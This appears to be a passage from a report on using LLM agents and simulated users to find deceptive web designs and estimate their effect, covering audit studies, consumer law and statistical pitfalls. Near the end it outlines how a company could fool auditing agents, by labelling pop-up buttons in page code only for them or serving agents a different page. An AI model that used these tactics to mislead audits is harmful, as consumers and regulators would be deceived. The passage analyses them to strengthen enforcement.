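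Researchers can also put real results in the prompt. Bang and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to predict how particular groups, such as women or younger voters, had answered poll questions. Its estimates were as accurate as those from a sample of 27 people in the group. When the prompt included the result for the whole population, they were as accurate as those from a sample of 163. A design team that knows how many of its users miss a fee could similarly include that figure and ask the model about older users. But the poll questions all came from one American poll, and adding a known result to the prompt doesn't remove bias the way a human sample of older users would.

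### Deceptive designs and scams

In deception research, calibration could reduce the number of people whom researchers have to deceive. To match the precision of 500 people, a study needs 500 × (1 − *r*²) people, which is 375 if the correlation *r* is 0.5 and 480 if it is 0.2. Sparing 20 people is worthwhile, but it doesn't justify an experiment that would otherwise be unacceptable.

The gains are likely to be even smaller when few people fall for the deception. Suppose 2% of people respond to a scam message, and a model correctly picks out a tenth of the population who are 11 times as likely to respond as everyone else (11% against 1%). Even with a prediction this good, the correlation between the prediction and what people do is only about 0.21, and the gain is 5%. Most of the people the model picks out don't respond, and nearly half of those who do are outside the group. A study of 500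 people would also include only about ten who respond, too few to choose the weight reliably.

The method may work better for sampling websites than for sampling people. A regulator might want to know the average share of customers that misleading checkout pages deceive across 1,000 shops. It could run agents on all 1,000, test 50 shops chosen at random on people, and use the difference between the two sets of results for those 50 to correct the agents' average. If the agents' results had a correlation of 0.5 with people's across shops, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 66 human-tested shops alone. In the two studies of deceptive patterns compared earlier, the agents' ranking of patterns agreed well with people's in one and hardly at all in the other, so the regulator would have to measure this correlation itself. The correction would apply only to the average, so the regulator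 couldn't rely on it in a case against any one shop.

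## What can go wrong when designers and regulators rely on simulated users

A regulator needs different evidence for a case against one shop than for an average across 1,000 shops. Suppose the shop's checkout page has a preticked box that adds a $5 delivery guarantee. A regulator could use agents to find the box, to estimate how many customers pay for the guarantee by mistake, or to prove that the page misleads them. An agent can be good at finding such boxes but useless for the other two tasks, because the box is part of the page, while the number of misled customers depends on how people behave.

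Guo and colleagues suggest that regulators could use agents to look for deceptive designs on a large scale, and that designers could use them to catch manipulative pages before launch. Companies such as Walmart consult simulated customers about new features, but it is unclear whether any company or regulator has relied on agents to estimate how many people a design deceives, let alone to prove deception in court.

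### Agents that look for deceptive designs

The best evidence on finding deceptive designs comes from *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (March 2026), which tested an agent based on GPT-5 on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Californians have a legal right to see the data these companies hold on them. The agent had to find out how to request that data, open the request form without submitting it, and report which of eight types of deceptive pattern it had encountered, with evidence for each.

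The researchers also checked 100 of the sites by hand to compare their answers with the agent's. The sites were hard to label because some requirements, such as showing a passport, can be either a sensible check against fraud or an obstacle. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people who labelled the sites scored 0.52 on the first 20 and, after discussing their differences, 0.74 on the next 20.

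The agent's accuracy depended on its instructions. Each row of the table adds something to the prompt in the row above.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Share of its reports that were right | Share of the patterns it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the eight patterns | 70.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| The role of an auditor | 63.6% | 49.9% | 73.3% |
| Worked examples | 83.5% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.7% | 88.0% | 74.4% |

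Telling the model that it was an auditor made it report problems more readily, and half of its reports were then wrong. Worked examples fixed this, but many of them were based on the same 100 sites used in the test, so the results in the last two rows are probably a little optimistic.

The figures also cover only the 81% of sites where the agent finished the task. Security checks designed to block software, such as CAPTCHAs, caused about a quarter of the failures. In another tenth, the agent couldn't find a way to make the request. The researchers counted these as technical failures, although they acknowledge that a route nobody can find may itself be a deceptive design. Some of the worst sites may therefore be missing from the results.

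The agent found 91% of the cases in which a company added unnecessary steps, but only 40.5% of those in which it hid information. If 100 sites hide information and the agent finishes its task on 81 of them, it will report about 33. This weakness is serious because hidden information deceived more people than any other pattern in the study by Guo and colleagues.

Still, the agent cost about 52 cents per site, or roughly $240 for all 456. The researchers recommend using it to decide which sites a person should look at and having people judge the borderline cases.

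### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something that matters to their decision. If a company targets a particular group, such as older people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond.

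The FTC doesn't have to show that a practice misled anyone. In 1992, a federal appeals court agreed that the FTC could rely on its own reading of Kraft's advertisements, without a survey, to conclude that they made misleading claims about the calcium in cheese slices. So a recording of the page might be enough evidence in a case about a hidden fee. An agent could make the recording, and nobody would need to know how often the agent had missed the fee.

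Likely effect also matters in European Union law. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the usual question is whether a practice is likely to distort the decisions of the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. According to the directive's preamble, this is "not a statistical test". Judges decide how such a consumer would typically react, though they may order a survey if they find the question difficult. In 2024, the EU's highest court accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. This is a problem for simulation, because the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested lacked several common biases.

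In tests by Cuvin and colleagues, fake social proof worked on GPT-5 five times as often as on people. So for at least this common design, even if an agent reads carefully, we can't treat it as the average consumer and infer that a page that fools it would also fool a careful person. That inference is plausible for hidden fees.

The directive has a separate test for practices likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group whose members are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could have foreseen this effect, judges consider the average member of that group. The UK keeps similar tests in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which adds people's circumstances to the causes of vulnerability. A simulated result could support a claim about such a group only if someone had shown that the simulation behaves as the group does.

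Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act also bans online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 25 excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU privacy law, which leaves a considerable gap. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its blue check mark, which implied that X had verified the account. A regulator can make this case from the design and the company's own procedures, without simulating users.

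### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The regulation would keep the directive's contents and add new rules on deceptive design. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal.

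Article 10 would ban any trader with an online interface from designing it in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The ban would cover ordinary shops as well as platforms. An annex would list designs that are always illegal, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives false low-stock claims, preticked extras and nagging pop-ups as examples. Under the plans, the Commission could investigate some infringements that affect many EU countries and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

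The blacklist would make agents more useful to regulators. If preticked extras are always illegal, a regulator only has to show that the box was already ticked, not how many people overlooked it. An agent could also help show that a low-stock claim is false by visiting the same product page every day for a month and recording that the shop always had "only two left". These tasks only require the agent to record what is on the page, so it doesn't matter whether it shops like a person.

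The regulator would still have to argue that a design not on the list is likely to deceive people. The proposal would also widen the definition of vulnerability to cover personal circumstances as well as categories such as the old or disabled. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this change. Someone recently widowed, for example, might be vulnerable to a pushy insurance page. Recently bereaved people would be difficult to recruit for a study, and it would be wrong to trick them, so a company might be tempted to simulate them. But it would then have no human results to check the simulation against.

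Companies may also want quick answers because the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers that short for a law that requires so many businesses to redesign their interfaces.

### Surveys and simulations in court

Some American judges used to exclude surveys of real people as hearsay because the respondents weren't in court to testify. A 1963 decision about Zippo lighters helped to establish that judges can admit properly conducted surveys. The reference manual for US federal judges now advises them to consider whether a survey covered the right population, used a representative sample, asked clear questions that didn't suggest an answer, and had a control group. In a survey testing whether a page misleads people, the control group might see an honest version, which shows how many people would make the same mistake without the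 deceptive design.

A simulated survey can have clear questions and a control group, but it doesn't have a sample of the population. The expert who presents it would have to explain why a model's answers are evidence about the shop's customers. The other side could then run the simulation again with different settings. In the tests by Cummins, such changes were enough to reverse the result, so each side's expert could probably produce a simulation that suits their client. The experts might also be unable to reproduce the original result if the developer has withdrawn the model by the time of the trial.

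In 2025, US judicial rulemakers published a draft rule that would hold machine output offered without an expert witness to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony. A simulation of customers might meet that standard if the regulator had corrected the simulated answers with a human sample, but the judge would then probably be more interested in the human sample.

English judges are more sceptical of surveys. In a trade mark dispute between Interflora and Marks & Spencer, the Court of Appeal held in 2012 that judges should admit a survey only if it is likely to be of real value and worth its cost. They are unlikely to admit a simulation of the same survey more readily.

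When American judges rely on percentages, they don't require that a majority of people be misled. In a 1973 case about Firestone's tyre advertisements, a federal appeals court wrote that it would find it hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement had misled 10% or 15% of the public. Overestimating how many people a design misleads matters most around this level. A design that misleads 31% of people is well above it, whether the regulator uses the human rate or the agents' higher one. But if a design misleads 5% of people and 40% of agents, a simulation will make a weak case look strong.

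### How agents could misdirect enforcement

No judge examines the evidence a regulator uses when it chooses which cases to bring. In the tests by Cuvin and colleagues, deceptive patterns succeeded on 31% of people's attempts and, for most of the agents, on about 70%. If a million customers came across such a design and each misled customer lost $5, the total loss would be $1.55 million at the human rate and about $3.5 million at the agent rate. A regulator that demanded refunds based on the agent rate would be asking for more than twice what customers had lost.

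The regulator could try to correct the agent's results by scaling them down. GPT-5's overall rate was 70.8%, so this means multiplying each result by 31 ÷ 70.8, or about 0.44. The table applies this factor to the six types of pattern, assuming that a million customers see each one.

| Pattern | Misled, at the human rate | Misled, at GPT-5's rate | Misled, at GPT-5's rate scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|
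| Sneaking | 545,000 | 625,000 | 274,000 |
| Obstruction | 440,000 | 959,000 | 420,000 |
| Forced action | 338,000 | 650,000 | 285,000 |
| Misdirection | 233,000 | 509,000 | 223,000 |
| Urgency | 227,000 | 768,000 | 336,000 |
| Social proof | 177,000 | 886,000 | 388,000 |

Scaling the estimates works well for obstruction and misdirection, but it halves the estimate for sneaking, which was already nearly right, and leaves the estimate for social proof at more than twice the human figure. It also can't change how the patterns rank.

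Suppose the regulator can tackle only two of the six patterns. Based on GPT-5's results, it would choose obstruction and social proof, which together mislead 617,000 people. Based on the human results, it would choose sneaking and obstruction, which mislead 985,000. By relying on the agent, the regulator would help 368,000 fewer people and spend half its effort on social proof, the pattern people resist best.

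Relying on the agent would have done no harm if the regulator had used the results of Guo and colleagues, where hidden information and preselection were the two most effective patterns for both people and GPT-5. But the regulator can't know whether an agent's results match people's without testing people. It should also consider how much each victim loses. A customer who gives up on cancelling a subscription may pay $15 a month for years, while a hidden fee may cost $5 once, so there can be good reasons to start with obstruction regardless of the agent's results.

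### A design that passes the test and traps older people

Agents can also make a harmful design look safe. No study has measured how often older people and agents fall for the same deceptive pages, so the figures in this example are invented.

A streaming service puts its cancellation link in small, pale grey text at the bottom of a long page. A regulator's agent reads the link in the page code and fails to cancel only 5% of the time. Customers under 65 fail just as often, because most have seen links like this before, but customers over 65 fail 40% of the time.

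| | Customers who try to cancel | Fail, according to the agent | Really fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 800,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Over 65 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 120,000 |

The agent's estimate is exactly right for four fifths of the customers, but it misses 70,000 people whom the page traps. If the regulator investigates only pages that trap at least 10% of customers, it will drop this one, because the agent's estimate is 5% and the true figure is 12%. It would also have no reason to look at older customers separately.

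A small human test would have exposed the problem. If 20 people over 65 try to cancel and the true failure rate is 40%, there is only about a 0.4% chance that two or fewer will fail. The regulator could run this test in a few days, but only if it thinks to test older people.

### False reassurance for designers

Designers face the same errors with less scrutiny, because nobody outside the company sees their tests. A human study with no blind participants has no results for blind users, and someone may notice the gap. A simulation can produce results for every group, so the designer sees a figure for blind users that looks as reliable as the others, even if the model poorly simulates how blind people shop.

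A good result from many agents can also look like stronger evidence than it is. If 300 randomly chosen customers try a page and none are trapped, the company can be 95% confident that the page traps fewer than 1% of its customers. (If it trapped 1%, the chance that none of the 300 would be trapped is 0.99^300, or about 5%.) This calculation doesn't work for 300 copies of one agent, because their results aren't independent.

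*Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece by Allen Porter for political campaigners, describes a campaign manager who asks a model what undecided voters thought of last night's debate. The model gives a sensible answer within minutes. Porter writes, "The problem is that no voter actually gave it." He worries most about plausible answers, since people would throw out ridiculous ones. A simulated customer who calls a cancellation page "clear and easy to follow" poses the same risk, because a designer who already wanted to launch the page has no reason to doubt the answer.

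### Tuning a page until the simulator approves

The risk grows when a company uses the same simulator repeatedly. Suppose a team tries 50 versions of a sign-up page and keeps the one that traps the fewest simulated customers. The versions would trap 20% of real customers on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across versions. The simulator's errors have the same standard deviation and are unrelated to the true rates.

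The simulated results then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. The lowest of 50 such results will typically be about 2.25 standard deviations, or 16 points, below the average, which puts it at 4%. But only half of that 16-point improvement is real. The other half comes from picking a version on which the simulator happened to be too optimistic. The team has improved its page, but it believes the page traps 4% of people when it really traps about 12%.

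If the simulator makes the same mistake each time, testing the winning page with it again won't reveal the mistake. The team has to test the page on people who played no part in choosing it.

The errors in this example are accidental, but a team that tunes a design against an agent can also learn what the agent responds to. If agents keep missing a fee, the team can add a paragraph that explains it. The agents will read it and pass the test, but most customers will skip it. For a similar reason, Cuvin and colleagues allowed only one round of refining their deceptive patterns against an agent.

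If a dishonest company knew that a regulator used Browser Use, the software that draws boxes around buttons, it could deliberately label the buttons on its pop-ups clearly in the page code for the agent while keeping the pop-ups nearly impossible for people to close.

A company could also show agents a different page from the one it shows people. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. The researchers who audited the data brokers chose not to disguise their agent as an ordinary visitor, because they thought a disguise would undermine websites' legitimate defences. That is reasonable for academics, but it means websites could have detected the agent. A regulator would need to visit some of the same pages from ordinary devices and compare what appears. According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 29 of the proposed Digital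 Fairness Act would ban conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. This might cover a page built to fool inspectors, but the regulator would have to discover the page first.

### Rules on disclosure

Professional rules can stop people from mistaking a simulation for a survey, though they can't make the simulation accurate. Pew Research Center has gone furthest by not simulating public opinion in its polls. It uses AI for other work, such as sorting written answers into categories. Deane writes that when Pew meaningfully uses AI to produce its research, it describes this in the report's methodology section.

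ESOMAR, an international association of market researchers, takes a more permissive approach. In 2024 it published 20 questions for buyers to ask companies that sell AI-based research, such as where the data comes from and how people oversee the system. The 2025 edition of its joint code with the International Chamber of Commerce also calls for openness about AI and synthetic data. This approach leaves much of the checking to buyers, who often know less about the product than the seller does.

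The 2021 revision of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) code of ethics requires pollsters to disclose details including whom they surveyed, how they selected them, when they surveyed them, and what questions they asked. The revision predates the market for simulated participants, but its disclosure rules work well as a test of simulated studies too. A company that sells "10,000 responses" from a simulation would have to disclose that it surveyed no people. To be equally informative about the simulation, it would need to name the model and its version, publish the prompt, say how many other setups it tried, and report the human results it used as a check. Regulators could ask for the same details whenever a company cites a simulated test to defend a design.

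### Agents as a first screen

The case for using agents is strongest when a person will check their findings. Guo and colleagues recommend agents as a first line of evaluation, particularly for designs that exploit people's psychological weaknesses, because testing these on people straight away could be unethical. A team could fix the most obvious traps first and expose human participants only to the designs that remain.

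Agents can be of great benefit to a regulator. Suppose that 2,000 of a country's 10,000 online shops use a particular deceptive pattern, and that an agent does as well on shops as the best version of the data broker auditor did on average. It would get through 8,100 of the shops and find the pattern in 74.4% of those that use it. The published figures imply that it would also wrongly report about 6% of those that don't.

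| | Shops |
|---|---|
| Reported correctly | 1,205 |
| Reported wrongly | 389 |
| Use the pattern but not reported | 795 |

Reviewers would check 1,594 shops and find the pattern in 1,205 of them, compared with about 319 if they picked the same number of shops at random. For roughly $5,200 in agent costs, they would catch almost four times as many offenders with the same amount of human work. Wrong reports would do little harm, because a reviewer would look at each page before the regulator contacted the shop.

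The regulator would still have missed 795 shops, or two in five of those that use the pattern, so it shouldn't tell any shop that it has passed. It could also have its reviewers check a random sample of 200 unreported shops. They would expect to find the pattern in about 19, and could use that count to estimate how many offenders the agent had missed in total. If the 19 had something in common, such as a fee that appears only after a visitor opens a menu, the regulator could change the agent's instructions before the next round.
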